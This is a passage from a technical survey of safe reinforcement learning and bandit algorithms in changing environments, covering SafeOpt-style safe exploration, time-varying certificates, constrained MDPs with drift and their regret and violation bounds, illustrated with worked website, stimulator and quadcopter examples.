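The safety test that didn't account for change failed most often when change was slow. Faster change made its performance estimates noisier and its confidence intervals wider, so it kept the safe policy more often. Under slow drift, the intervals were narrow enough for the test to approve policies that were about to become worse. A company therefore can't assume that such a test is adequate just because its environment changes slowly.

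SPIN also improved on the safe recommender policy more than the stationary test did whenever the environment changed, by 0.28 against 0.12 at the slow speed. Without change, the stationary test improved more, by 0.85 against 0.62. In the diabetes simulation, the two methods made similar improvements, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near the target, even though performance didn't exactly follow the assumed kind of curve.

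SPIN's failure rate still exceeded the 5% target at the medium and fast speeds. Its confidence intervals are guaranteed to be accurate only as the number of episodes grows, and it reuses test data to save time, which makes successive tests dependent. A 5% failure rate per update would also mean an average of one bad deployment every 20 updates. An abrupt change, such as damage to a robot, violates the assumption of smooth change.

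The past policies must also have given every action some minimum probability in every state, or the data can't show how a new policy would have performed. SPIN controls when a new policy replaces the old one, but it relies on earlier exploration and doesn't make that exploration safe.

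## Safe sets and their loss of validity over time

An exploration budget allows bad actions as long as good ones offset them. When a single bad action can injure a patient or wreck a machine, the learner needs evidence that an action is safe before trying it. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), the learner gets this evidence from similar actions, starting from one known to be safe and working outwards. One application is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where a bad setting can be painful. The method would not help with the website's three pages, because complaints about one page provide no information about the others.

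### Gaussian processes

Sui and colleagues model the unknown outcomes as a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth functions. Its kernel k(x, x′) states how closely the outcomes of actions x and x′ are related, and usually falls with the distance between them. Suppose every outcome has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before any data arrive, and each measurement has noise with variance σ². After one measurement y at action x₁, the prediction for action x is

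mean = k(x, x₁) · y / (1 + σ²)

variance = 1 − k(x, x₁)² / (1 + σ²)

With the common kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two actions, and σ² = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.10 at x₁, 0.48 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.99 at a distance of 2. One trial therefore greatly reduces uncertainty about nearby actions but barely reduces it for distant ones. With more data, matrices replace the single numbers in these formulas.

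### The SafeOpt algorithm

SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, requires every outcome to be at least h. It starts from a seed set of actions known to be safe. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how steep the function can be: the outcomes of two actions a distance d apart differ by at most Ld. In each round it does the following:

1. Compute a confidence interval for each action, and keep only the part that lies inside all earlier intervals for that action.
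2. Certify every action x′ that is close enough to some safe action x. The condition is ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, where ℓ(x) is the lower bound for x.
3. Find the possible maximizers. These are the safe actions whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set.
4. Find the expanders. These are the safe actions that would certify at least one new action if their outcome were as good as their upper bound.
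5. Try the maximizer or expander with the widest interval.

The expanders matter because the best action may lie outside the current safe set, and the agent may have to try mediocre actions to reach it. In simulations on 100 random functions, Sui and colleagues also tested a UCB rule that chose only among actions certified as safe. This rule sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it ignored actions with low rewards at the edge of the safe set.

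The SafeOpt theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm tries only safe actions and eventually finds one within ε of the best it can safely reach. The bound on the time this takes is proportional to the number of reachable actions divided by ε², apart from factors that usually grow more slowly. The theorem does not bound the reward lost during the search. *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) analyses this loss, called regret, for a safe variant of the Gaussian-process UCB algorithm.

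The proof needs very wide intervals. Each extends √β standard deviations either side of the mean, with

β = 2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ)

where B limits the complexity of the function and γ measures how much t observations can reveal about it. Even if γ were only 1, the interval in round 100 would extend 363 standard deviations each way at δ = 5%. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2024), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, use 2 standard deviations and note that this value is widely used. The safety theorem does not cover that choice.

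### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a therapist can set the strength of a stimulator, and the patient's response score must be at least 2. Setting 2 is known to be safe and has a score of 3. The score rises by 0.5 per unit to 5 at setting 6, then falls at the same rate and drops below 2 after setting 12. It is above 2 again from setting 14 and reaches 8 at setting 26. The learner knows only that L = 1. It measures each setting until the margin of error is 0.2, then moves to the highest setting it has certified.

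| Setting tested | True score | Lower bound | Highest certified setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 2.80 | 3.40 | 3.20 | 4.00 |
| 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 5.80 |
| 5.80 | 4.90 | 4.70 | 8.50 |
| 8.50 | 3.75 | 3.55 | 10.05 |
| 10.05 | 2.98 | 2.78 | 10.83 |

The steps are long where the score is well above the limit of 2 and shorten as the score approaches it. Further tests get closer to setting 11.6, where the true score is 2.2, but never pass it. If the therapist had assumed L = 0.4, below the true slope, the test at 8.5 would have certified settings up to about 12.4, some of which are unsafe.

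The learner never reaches the best setting, 26. A test that certifies a setting at some distance also certifies every closer setting, since closer settings can differ by less. Certifying a setting beyond the gap between 12 and 14 would therefore also certify the unsafe settings within it, however much data the learner had. The learner would need a second safe starting point beyond the gap, or a method that accepts some risk of crossing it. Holzapfel and colleagues mention variants of the GoSafe algorithm, which add strategies for preventing crashes.

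### Safe linear bandits

If outcomes are linear in the action, trying a safe action also provides information about distant actions. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure in proportion to the dose. A larger drop is better, but it must never exceed 20 points. If the drop is known to be at most 4 points per unit of the drug, doses up to 5 units are safe from the start. If trials narrow the estimated effect to between 1.9 and 2.1 points per unit, the learner can certify doses up to 20/2.1, or about 9.5 units.

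*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) extends this to several dimensions with an algorithm called Safe-LUCB. The algorithm first draws random actions from a small set that is safe for every coefficient vector of the permitted length. It then builds a confidence set for the coefficients, certifies the actions that are safe for every vector in that set, and chooses optimistically among them. The true safe set is convex, so it has no separate regions.

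The regret depends on the safety gap, the distance between the best safe action and the limit. If the gap is positive and known, a first phase of order log T rounds is enough to certify the best action, and the regret is of order √T log T. But if the drug's true effect is 2 points per unit, the best dose is exactly 10, where the gap is zero, and the learner can only approach that dose as its estimates improve. After T′ random trials the estimates are off by an amount of order 1/√T′, so the total loss is of order T′ + T/√T′. Choosing T′ near T^(2/3) gives regret of order T^(2/3) log T. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the regret over a million rounds is 10,000, compared with 1,000 when the gap is positive. Amani and colleagues leave open whether another algorithm could do better when the gap is zero.

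### How long a certificate lasts

SafeOpt never removes an action from its safe set. This is correct if outcomes stay the same, but under drift an action that was safe last month may now be harmful. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to whole policies in reinforcement learning, and its safe set also only grows. The paper gives adaptation to evolving environments as a reason for learning in the real world, but its guarantee assumes fixed dynamics.

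Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, assume a known limit on how much any outcome can change in one step. If this limit is a constant λ, a certificate based on a test at distance d remains valid for

(ℓ(x) − h − Ld) / λ

steps after the test. The table applies this to the stimulator.

| Setting | Margin above the limit | Steps at λ = 0.001 | Steps at λ = 0.01 | Steps at λ = 0.1 |
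|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 (starting point) | 0.80 | 800 | 80 | 8 |
| 4.00 | 1.80 | 1,800 | 180 | 18 |
| 5.80 | 2.70 | 2,700 | 270 | 27 |
| 7.50 (untested, 1.7 from setting 5.80) | 1.00 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 10.83 (untested, at the edge) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The safety guarantee lapses first at the edge of the safe set, where the learner has to explore to expand the set. It also lapses at the starting point, because the therapist knew only that this point was safe at the beginning.

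Once a setting's certificate has expired, the learner can't test the setting to find out whether it is still safe, because the test itself could hurt the patient. The learner has to either retest the setting before its certificate expires or recertify it from a neighbouring setting whose certificate is still valid.

Retesting cannot restore full certainty, because earlier measurements become outdated while the learner collects new ones. Suppose a single measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5 and λ is 0.01. The average of the last n measurements at one setting has a 95% margin of 0.98/√n, and drift can separate it from the next score by up to 0.01(n + 1)/2. The sum of these two errors reaches its minimum of 0.32 at about 21 measurements. The learner therefore cannot keep a setting certified this way if its score is less than 0.32 above the limit, however often it tests that setting. With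 λ = 0.1, the minimum error is about 0.74. With λ = 0.5, it is 1.44, and the learner can no longer certify even its starting point, whose true score is only 1 above the limit.

These certificates depend on λ being right. If the therapist assumes 0.01 but the scores can fall by 0.02 per step, the certificate for setting 4 may be false after 90 steps. The learner would still treat it as valid for another 90 steps, by which time the score could be 1.8 below the limit. Assuming 0.02 when the truth is 0.01 would be safe, but would halve the time each certificate stays valid. A sudden jump is harder to allow for, because λ would have to be at least as large as the jump at every step when one might occur.

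### A kernel over space and time

TVSafeOpt, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, extends SafeOpt to account for safe sets losing validity over time. Before each step, it widens every old confidence interval by the largest possible change, then intersects it with the new interval from the Gaussian process. It also subtracts the possible change when it certifies actions as safe, so the safe set can shrink. Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every certified action is safe at that step. If no action qualifies, the algorithm stops, which works only if doing nothing is safe.

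The Gaussian process's uncertainty also grows as its data age. Its kernel multiplies the similarity of two actions by the similarity of the times at which the learner tried them. In one experiment, the time factor for the safety function is exp(−n²/450) for measurements n steps apart. By the formula above, and with almost no noise, the standard deviation at an action measured once is 0.07 after one step, 0.32 after five, 0.80 after 15 and 0.99 after 30. *Asymptotic Performance of Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes an alternative from 2016, in which the time factor is (1 − ε)^(n/2). With ε = 1%, the standard deviation takes about 100 steps to reach 0.80 instead of 15. The choice of kernel is therefore an assumption about the speed of change. If the time factor decays too slowly, the intervals are too narrow and the safe set may include harmful actions, and if it decays too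 fast, the safe set shrinks unnecessarily.

Li and colleagues first tested TVSafeOpt on a disc-shaped safe region that moved back and forth every 50 steps. The starting point was outside the region for part of each cycle. At the three points in time they show, every action TVSafeOpt certified was safe, while SafeOpt's safe sets included unsafe actions. TVSafeOpt also had 77.3% lower regret.

The second test simulated a station with three gas compressors, where wear, demand and operating conditions changed over time. The table compares TVSafeOpt with two alternatives, the second of which is a conventional method that approximates the compressors' operating limits with straight lines.

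| TVSafeOpt's result | Compared with SafeOpt | Compared with the linear approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions in the safe set | 73.9% fewer | 97.6% fewer |
| Share of the truly safe region covered | 40.0% less | 61.4% less |
| Cumulative regret | 74.9% higher | 208.1% higher |

A reduction of 73.9% still leaves about a quarter as many unsafe actions in the safe set as SafeOpt, although the theorem guarantees with high probability that there are none. The theorem's assumptions probably did not hold exactly. Li and colleagues say that the Lipschitz constants are hard to estimate in practice, and their experimental details include a version that does not use them. That version certifies any action whose current lower bound meets the limit, so only the kernel accounts for drift.

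TVSafeOpt is proven to find a near-optimal action only if the environment stops changing. Even without safety constraints, regret cannot be expected to level off under constant drift. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (Mandl and Kekkonen, 2026) bounds the average regret per round by order ε^(1/4), ignoring logarithms, where ε is the rate of drift. Drift must be 16 times slower to halve this bound. The paper also shows that the confidence intervals don't need to widen as the run gets longer, because a failed interval in one round adds only a limited amount to expected regret. This argument doesn't apply when every unsafe action must be avoided. If each round's interval fails with probability 1%, about ten fail in 1,000 rounds, and any of them could certify a harmful action as safe.

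Change can also come from other learners. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) considers machines, such as vehicles in a platoon, that each tune their own controllers but share one reward. Each machine has access only to its neighbours' settings, so the reward appears to drift when a distant machine changes its settings. The algorithm uses a kernel over space and time to predict the reward one step ahead, and certifies settings as safe based on that prediction. The kernel is built for slow change at the start and end of tuning and faster change in the middle, when the machines have larger safe sets to explore. The method worked in simulations, but its confidence intervals require a known limit on the complexity of the changing reward function, and the kernel would not fit a group that tunes at a different pace.

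### Resetting when observations contradict the model

Event-Triggered SafeOpt (ETSO), an algorithm by Holzapfel and colleagues, assumes that the environment stays constant between abrupt changes and does not model the speed of change. After each trial, it compares the result with its model's prediction. If the difference exceeds an allowance for the model's uncertainty and measurement noise, ETSO discards the old data, returns to a backup controller and starts exploring again from there. It keeps making this comparison after it has finished exploring and settled on a controller.

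ETSO does not need the rate of change, but its safety guarantee rests on other assumptions:

- The backup controller is safe under all conditions that can occur.
- The environment stays constant for some minimum time between changes.
- The test detects every change that matters.
- The settings in use when a change happens do not cause a failure before the algorithm can react.

The last assumption is necessary because ETSO detects a change only after completing a trial under the new conditions. If the change makes the current settings dangerous immediately, the quadcopter crashes before any reset. ETSO may also miss slow drift, because it checks one result at a time and a small change in each round may never exceed the allowance. Change-point tests like GLR instead compare whole series of rewards. The allowance is also largest during exploration, when the learner picks the settings it is least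 sure about. Li and colleagues criticize the approach because the trigger may not fire reliably.

Holzapfel and colleagues tuned four parameters of a small quadcopter's position controller, with each flight as one trial. They then altered the flight path or the gains of a second controller that keeps the quadcopter level. They compared ETSO with two versions of SafeOpt, one that explored throughout and one that stopped exploring after a fixed number of flights. The table shows crashes after the change in gains.

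| Test | ETSO | SafeOpt, limited exploration | SafeOpt, unlimited exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, gains reduced to 65% | 0 | 0 | 50 of 50 runs |
| Real quadcopter, gains reduced to 40% | 0 | 2 of 10 runs | 2 of 10 runs |

In the simulation, the controller that SafeOpt had already chosen did not crash after the change. The crashes happened because SafeOpt kept exploring a safe set that was out of date. The hardware result is weaker evidence for ETSO, because even if ETSO's true crash rate were also 20%, it would have about an 11% chance of completing ten runs without a crash.

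When the quadcopter had to fly a different figure at the same height, performance hardly changed and ETSO did not reset, so it did not have to relearn. When the new path included changes in altitude, ETSO reset and then outperformed both versions of SafeOpt in simulation. The researchers had lowered the trigger's threshold for these tests because the theoretical threshold rises over time, which could cause ETSO to miss later changes. A lower threshold also makes false alarms more likely. False alarms are safe if the backup controller is, but the learner loses its data and has to fly with that inferior controller again.

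### Limiting how often violations occur

Conformal SafeOpt, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, allows a small share α of actions to be unsafe. It keeps a score that rises by η(1 − α) after each violation and falls by ηα after each safe round, where η controls how fast it adapts. The score determines the width of the confidence intervals. At a score of 0 or below, the intervals have no width and the learner relies only on its average predictions. At 0.5 they extend 0.67 standard deviations each way, at 0.9 they extend 1.64, and at 1 they are unlimited, so the learner has to use an action already known to be safe.

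If the score starts at zero, it can never exceed 1 + η, so the number of violations in t rounds is at most

αt + (1 + η)/η

The algorithm aims slightly below the permitted rate to make up for the second term. The argument holds however outcomes change, provided the learner observes every violation and always has a safe action to fall back on. Violations can still cluster, as they can under an exploration budget without a cap, because earlier safe rounds offset later violations. With α = 1%, after 1,000 safe rounds the score is so low that ten violations in a row would not widen the intervals.

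*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) applies this method to medical trials in which a new treatment must not be much worse than the standard one. The learner never sees how the same patient would have responded to the standard treatment, so it estimates an upper bound on that response from earlier patients. That bound can become outdated if the mix of patients changes. After an abrupt change, the algorithm pauses and gives more weight to earlier patients who resemble the new ones. Under gradual drift, it gives more weight to recent patients and uses the standard treatment in every other round to keep the data current, which leaves half of the rounds for testing new treatments.

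## Constraints that hold on average in changing decision processes

Unlike a safe set, a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) limits only the expected total cost of a policy π. The learner has to

maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ c

where R(π) is the expected total reward in an episode, C(π) is the expected total safety cost and c is the limit. Ding and Lavaei instead require a "utility" to stay above a minimum, which is the same condition with the signs reversed.

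The best policy in a CMDP often chooses between actions at random. If each visitor to the website is one episode and the limit on complaints is 5%, the best policy shows page B (8% complaints) to a random half of visitors and page A (2%) to the rest, which gets 0.55 clicks per visitor. Page C has fewer clicks and more complaints than A, so the company can ignore it.

### A price on cost

Primal-dual algorithms replace the limit with a price λ on each unit of cost. The learner tries to maximize the Lagrangian

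R(π) − λ · (C(π) − c)

and adjusts the price as it goes. The price rises after an episode above the limit and falls after an episode below it, but never goes below zero:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size · (C(π) − c))

If each complaint is counted as λ lost clicks, page A has a value of 0.5 − 0.02λ and page B has a value of 0.6 − 0.08λ. The two are equal at λ ≈ 1.67. The learner chooses B when λ is lower than this and A when it is higher.

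Suppose the company knows these rates and updates its policy once a day. It starts with even odds of showing A or B and a penalty on complaints of zero. Each morning it multiplies the odds of showing B instead of A by exp(20 · (B's value − A's value)). Each evening it adds 100 · (complaint rate − 5%) to the penalty.

| Day | Price in the morning | Share shown page B | Complaint rate | Price in the evening |
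|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 88% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 78% | 6.7% | 3.96 |
| 3 | 3.96 | 18% | 3.1% | 2.06 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 12% | 2.7% | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 51% | 5.1% | 0.06 |

On day 2 the penalty on complaints is high enough to favour page A, but the policy shifts only gradually, so complaints stay above the limit and the penalty rises again. By day 3 the learner has overcorrected. Day 6 is almost the same as day 1, and the cycle continues. Over the five days the company averages 0.55 clicks per visitor and 5.0% complaints, close to the best policy's results, even though complaints were far above the limit on two of them.

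### How safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

Over K episodes, the two ways of counting violations, with and without offsetting, are:

Net violation = Σₖ (C(πₖ) − c)

Positive violation = Σₖ max(0, C(πₖ) − c)

Over the five days above, the net violation is about −0.1 percentage points and the positive violation is 4.0.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such cancellation happens in practice. The experiments used random CMDPs with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which higher reward usually meant a worse safety score. Under the standard primal-dual algorithm, the safety score kept swinging above and below the limit. Changing the learning rate affected the speed of the swings but not their size.

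Their remedy is to pull the constraint's Lagrange multiplier slightly towards zero at every update and to reward the policy slightly for randomness. In the website example, a pull of strength 0.005 ends the swings within about ten days, but it also shifts the solution, and complaints settle at 5.8%. With a strength of 0.001 they settle at 5.2%, but settling takes several times longer.

Müller and colleagues weaken the pull as the planned number of episodes, K, increases. They prove that positive violation then grows no faster than K^0.93, and they prove the same bound for regret, again counting only episodes that fall short. At this rate, halving the average violation takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. They used hand-tuned settings in their simulations because the theoretical ones need many episodes to show any benefit.

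*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) improves the rates for both strong regret and positive violation to the square root of the number of episodes. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) keeps positive violation nearly constant by using safety margins that shrink over time. A bound on total positive violation also bounds the number of seriously unsafe episodes. For example, if the total is 1,000 over a million episodes, at most 10,000 of them can exceed the safety limit by 0.1 or more.

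### Violations at every step

Even positive violation allows some cancellation, because C(π) is an average over all possible outcomes of an episode. For example, showing page B to half of the visitors counts as no violation.

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, therefore count the excess cost of every state the learner visits. Their algorithm treats each state as safe until the data show otherwise. It then works backwards from the unsafe states to find states where every action might lead to danger, such as a car going too fast to take a bend, and avoids those too. Ignoring logarithms, the total violation in T steps is at most of order

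√(ST) + S²AH²

with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. For website sessions with ten states, three actions and five steps, the two terms are about 3,200 and 7,500 at a million steps. No algorithm can improve on √(ST) in general. If all unsafe states exceed the limit by at least some fixed amount, however, the violation stops growing with T.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) uses a penalty that never decreases, so safe steps cannot offset later violations. The penalty applies only to actions whose estimated cost exceeds the limit. The algorithm tries risky-looking actions early to learn quickly which ones are safe. Its positive violation is of order √K, which matches the lower bound's dependence on K.

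In all of these methods the learner discovers some dangers by running into them. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by assuming that the learner already knows a policy with a cost strictly below the limit. The learner follows that policy until its estimates are accurate enough, then chooses only among policies that meet the limit under cautious cost estimates. With high probability no episode's expected cost exceeds the limit, and regret over K episodes is still of order √K. If the learner knows only that such a policy exists and what it costs, the paper guarantees that the net violation stays below a constant. Both methods pool data from all past episodes, so their guarantees require costs and transitions that don't change from one episode to the next.

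### Ding and Lavaei's algorithm for drift

To follow drift, Ding and Lavaei add restarts to the primal-dual method. In each of M episodes, their algorithm does the following:

1. Multiply each action's probability by the exponential of a step size times its estimated value, which is its future reward plus λ times its future utility. Then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
2. Run the episode with this policy and record the rewards and utilities.
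3. Raise the price λ if the estimated utility is below the required minimum, and lower it if it is above.
4. Estimate the values again from recent data, with an optimistic bonus for actions the learner has rarely tried.

The algorithm discards its data every W episodes. Every L episodes it also resets the policy, giving every action the same probability. Without this reset, the probability of an action that had become good might be too low to recover in time.

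The resets are themselves a safety problem. With a million episodes and a total variation of 1, L is 10,000, so the learner returns to random behaviour 100 times. This is harmless on the website, because showing the three pages equally often produces a complaint rate of 4.3%. But after each reset, a robot would be as likely to take its most dangerous action as any other.

The policy also moves away from random behaviour very slowly. For the website, the theorem sets the step size in the policy update at 0.0003. At a price of zero, and ignoring the bonuses, the 10,000 updates before the next reset multiply the odds of page B over page A by only 1.35.

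### Two alternative assumptions about the constraint

Ding and Lavaei's guarantees require one of two assumptions about the constraint. One is a known margin γ: in every episode some policy, not necessarily the same one, satisfies the constraint with at least γ to spare. This limits how high the price needs to go. On the website, page A is 3 percentage points below the limit, so at a price of λ its Lagrangian is 0.5 + 0.03λ. At the optimal price no policy's Lagrangian can exceed the best permitted reward, 0.55, so that price is at most 1.67. In general it is at most H/γ, and the algorithm caps the price at twice this value. Regret and net violation are then both of order

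γ⁻¹ · S^(2/3) · A^(1/3) · H^(5/2) · M^(2/3) · V^(1/3)

ignoring logarithms. V adds up the changes in rewards, constraints and transitions as well as the changes in the optimal policy. The regret is dynamic, measured against the best permitted policy of each episode. The dependence on M and V is the same as for restarted bandit algorithms, but the other factors matter. For the website, with γ = 0.03, V = 1 and a million visitors, the expression is about 480,000. Showing everyone page B would produce only 30,000 excess complaints. Even without its hidden constants, the expression stays above that worst case until about four billion visitors.

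The alternative assumption, known local change, is that the learner knows how much the constraint and the transitions can change between policy resets, and that some policy meets the constraint in every episode, possibly with no margin. Ding and Lavaei suggest this assumption for energy systems with demand forecasts. It also suits a robot that must avoid fixed walls while chasing a moving target, because only the rewards change.

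Without a margin, the weight on the constraint may have no upper limit, so the algorithm pulls it towards zero, as Müller and colleagues do. The algorithm also adds the possible local change to its utility estimates, because a very large weight would magnify any underestimate. The company then has to accept more violation to get lower regret. Ignoring all factors except the number of episodes, M, a million episodes can have a regret of 10,000 with a violation of 100,000, or 31,600 of each.

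The problem is easier when only the rewards change. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) proves that both regret and violation can then be of order √K. The usual proof bounds the violation by comparing the learner with one optimal policy. When rewards change, each episode has its own optimal policy, so this argument would need a guarantee against a comparison policy that changes between episodes. The paper uses a different analysis instead.

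### Why no algorithm can promise zero violation

Suppose the company shows every visitor page A, and the page's complaint rate jumps from 2% to 8%. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,560 visitors are enough to tell these rates apart with a 1% chance of each kind of error. By then, the company will have received about 77 more complaints than the limit allows. A better test would need fewer visitors, but no test can detect the change before the first visitor after it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues' zero-violation guarantee would fail here because its known safe policy would no longer be safe.

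A learner may be unable to keep even its net violation small if it competes with the best fixed policy that meets the limit on average over the whole run. Suppose page A always draws complaints from exactly 5% of visitors, and page B draws them from 8% of the first 5,000 of 10,000 visitors. For the remaining 5,000, B's rate either falls to 2% or stays at 8%.

- If it falls, B averages 5% and is permitted throughout. A learner that showed A to the first half has lost 500 clicks.
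- If it stays at 8%, B is not permitted at all. A learner that showed B to the first half has 150 excess complaints and no way to offset them.

The learner has to choose before it knows which case it is in, and both losses grow in proportion to the number of visitors. In *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) attribute the general impossibility result to a 2009 paper by Mannor and colleagues. Ding and Lavaei avoid this problem because their comparison policy has to meet the limit in every episode. That policy would also show page A to the first half.

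Stradi and colleagues keep the harder comparison, but their guarantee weakens the more the constraints change. They measure this change by C, the total distance between the actual mean costs and the constant mean costs that fit them best. In the example, C is 300 if B's complaint rate falls. Positive violation is of order √T + C, even when rewards change arbitrarily.

Over T rounds in which the changes add up to C, regret is of order √T + C if the learner sees the cost of every arm. If it sees only the chosen arm's cost, regret rises to order √T + C√T. The algorithm starts with about √T rounds of uniform exploration, and the changes can shift an average over that many observations by about C/√T. Over T rounds, this error adds about C√T to regret. With a million rounds and C = 100, the two expressions equal 1,100 and 101,000.

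### Zero net violation in very long runs

*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) guarantees "zero constraint violation" under drift. This means that the expected net violation over the whole run is zero or less, so individual episodes can still violate the constraint. The method is model-free, meaning it estimates the value of each action directly instead of estimating transition probabilities.

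The algorithm divides the run into frames and restarts its estimates after each one. It aims for slightly more safety than the constraint requires, and the surplus offsets earlier violations. The penalty on complaints changes only between frames. With a million visitors and a variation budget of 1, each frame lasts about 4,000 visitors. If the penalty is below 1.67 and the estimates are accurate, the algorithm shows page B to everyone in the frame. This produces about 120 excess complaints, which later frames have to offset.

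Some policy must satisfy the constraint with a margin in every episode. The learner doesn't need to know the margin to run the algorithm, but the margin determines how long the run must be for the guarantee to apply. For the website's margin of 3 percentage points, the theorem requires about 7 × 10⁴⁵ visitors. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a run of any realistic length.

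Regret is of order K^(4/5) · V^(1/3) if the learner knows the variation budget V. If it doesn't, a higher-level bandit algorithm tunes the restarts, and the order rises to K^(8/9) · V^(1/3). With K = 1,000,000 episodes and V = 1, these expressions equal about 63,100 and 215,000. The learner has a better guarantee on net violation than Ding and Lavaei's algorithm, but more regret.

### Bandits with changing soft constraints

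*Bandits in Flux* (January 2026) studies the same problem without states. Its constraints are soft, meaning that the learner may break them at times as long as the average violation tends to zero. The algorithm, BCOMD, combines the update of λ with a method similar to Exp3. It shifts probability towards arms for which the estimated loss plus λ times the estimated cost is low, and forces some exploration by keeping every arm's probability above a minimum of order 1/√T.

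The price itself limits the net violation. In every round the price rises by at least the step size times the excess cost, so

net violation ≤ final price / step size

If one fixed mix of arms is safe by a margin in every round, the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint stays below a constant. With a step size of order 1/√T, net violation is then of order √T, however much the constraints change in other ways. Ding and Lavaei assume less, because they let the safe policy differ from one episode to the next.

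The constants are again large. With three pages and a margin of 3 percentage points, the violation bound is at least about 2 × 10⁸ · √T. This is smaller than the worst possible violation only after about 4 × 10¹⁹ visitors.

For dynamic regret, *Bandits in Flux* states a bound equal to the smaller of

√(PT) and V^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

where P is the path length of the best permitted mix of arms and V is the total change in the arms' losses. The V expression can't be right in general, because it ignores changes in the constraints. Suppose click probabilities never change, so V is zero, but page B's complaint rate is 0% or 20% for each visitor, at random. The comparison policy knows each rate in advance and earns about 0.558 clicks per visitor. A learner that can't predict the rate can show B to only 37.5% of visitors without exceeding the limit on average, and earns 0.538. It therefore loses about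 20,800 clicks over a million visitors, and this loss grows in proportion to T. The expression with P is consistent with this example, because the best permitted mix changes constantly.

A version that doesn't need to know P or V keeps the violation at order √T, but the path-length bound on regret rises to √P · T^(2/3). With P = 1 and a million rounds, the bound is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

In a simulation with 25 arms, the losses and constraints shifted from arm to arm six times. BCOMD had lower total loss and less constraint violation than R-GP-UCB, an algorithm that restarts a Gaussian process. This is limited evidence because both algorithms used the settings that worked best on that same sequence of changes. The simulation also left out a term that the proof uses to keep BCOMD's loss estimates from becoming negative.

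### Assumptions and guarantees compared

The table leaves out logarithms, constants, the safety margin and the numbers of states, actions and steps, except where S appears. M, K and T all stand for the length of the run.

| Method | What may change | What the guarantee needs | Regret | Violation | How violations count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | Nothing | A policy with a safety margin | K^0.93, static | K^0.93 | Positive, per episode |
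| Xiong and colleagues | Nothing | A policy that avoids all unsafe states | √T, static | √(ST) | Positive, per step |
| Ding and Lavaei, known margin | Rewards, constraints, transitions | Known V and margin | M^(2/3) · V^(1/3), dynamic | M^(2/3) · V^(1/3) | Net |
| Ding and Lavaei, known local change | Rewards, constraints, transitions | Known V and change between resets | M^(2/3) · V^(1/3) to M^(3/4) · V^(1/3), dynamic | M^(5/6) · V^(1/3) to M^(3/4) · V^(1/3) | Net |
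| Wei, Ghosh and colleagues | Rewards, constraints, transitions | A margin in every episode, a very long run | K^(4/5) · V^(1/3) if V is known, otherwise K^(8/9) · V^(1/3), dynamic | Zero | Net, in expectation |
| *Bandits in Flux* | Losses, constraints | One mix with a margin in every round | √(PT) if P is known, otherwise √P · T^(2/3), dynamic | √T | Net, in expectation |
| Stradi and colleagues | Losses, constraints | One mix with a margin in every round | √T + C√T, static | √T + C | Positive, per round |

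## Warm starts from data that may be out of date

Most of the methods so far start with no information except which default arm or policy is safe. In practice, a company or hospital usually has records of earlier actions and their results. A warm start uses these records from the first round, which can spare people many harmful trials. But the environment may have changed since the records were made, so the learner has to decide how much to rely on them.

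### How earlier data save trials

If click probabilities have stayed the same, a UCB algorithm can use data from past visitors as if it had collected the data itself. By the earlier rough calculation, it needs to show a bad page about 2 ln T / Δ² times, and past showings count towards that number. The table applies this to a million new visitors.

| Earlier visitors per page | New showings of page A | New showings of page C | Clicks lost |
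|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,763 | 691 | 415 |
| 500 | 2,263 | 191 | 264 |
| 1,000 | 1,763 | 0 | 176 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company's existing records of page A alone would save 276 of the 415 clicks, provided that the page still performs as it did.

Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, give the regret bound for two earlier algorithms that pool old and new data. With N(a) earlier samples of arm a, it is of order

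Σ max(ln T / Δ(a) − N(a) · Δ(a), 0)

where the sum covers the bad arms. Each earlier sample replaces one new trial and so saves that arm's gap.
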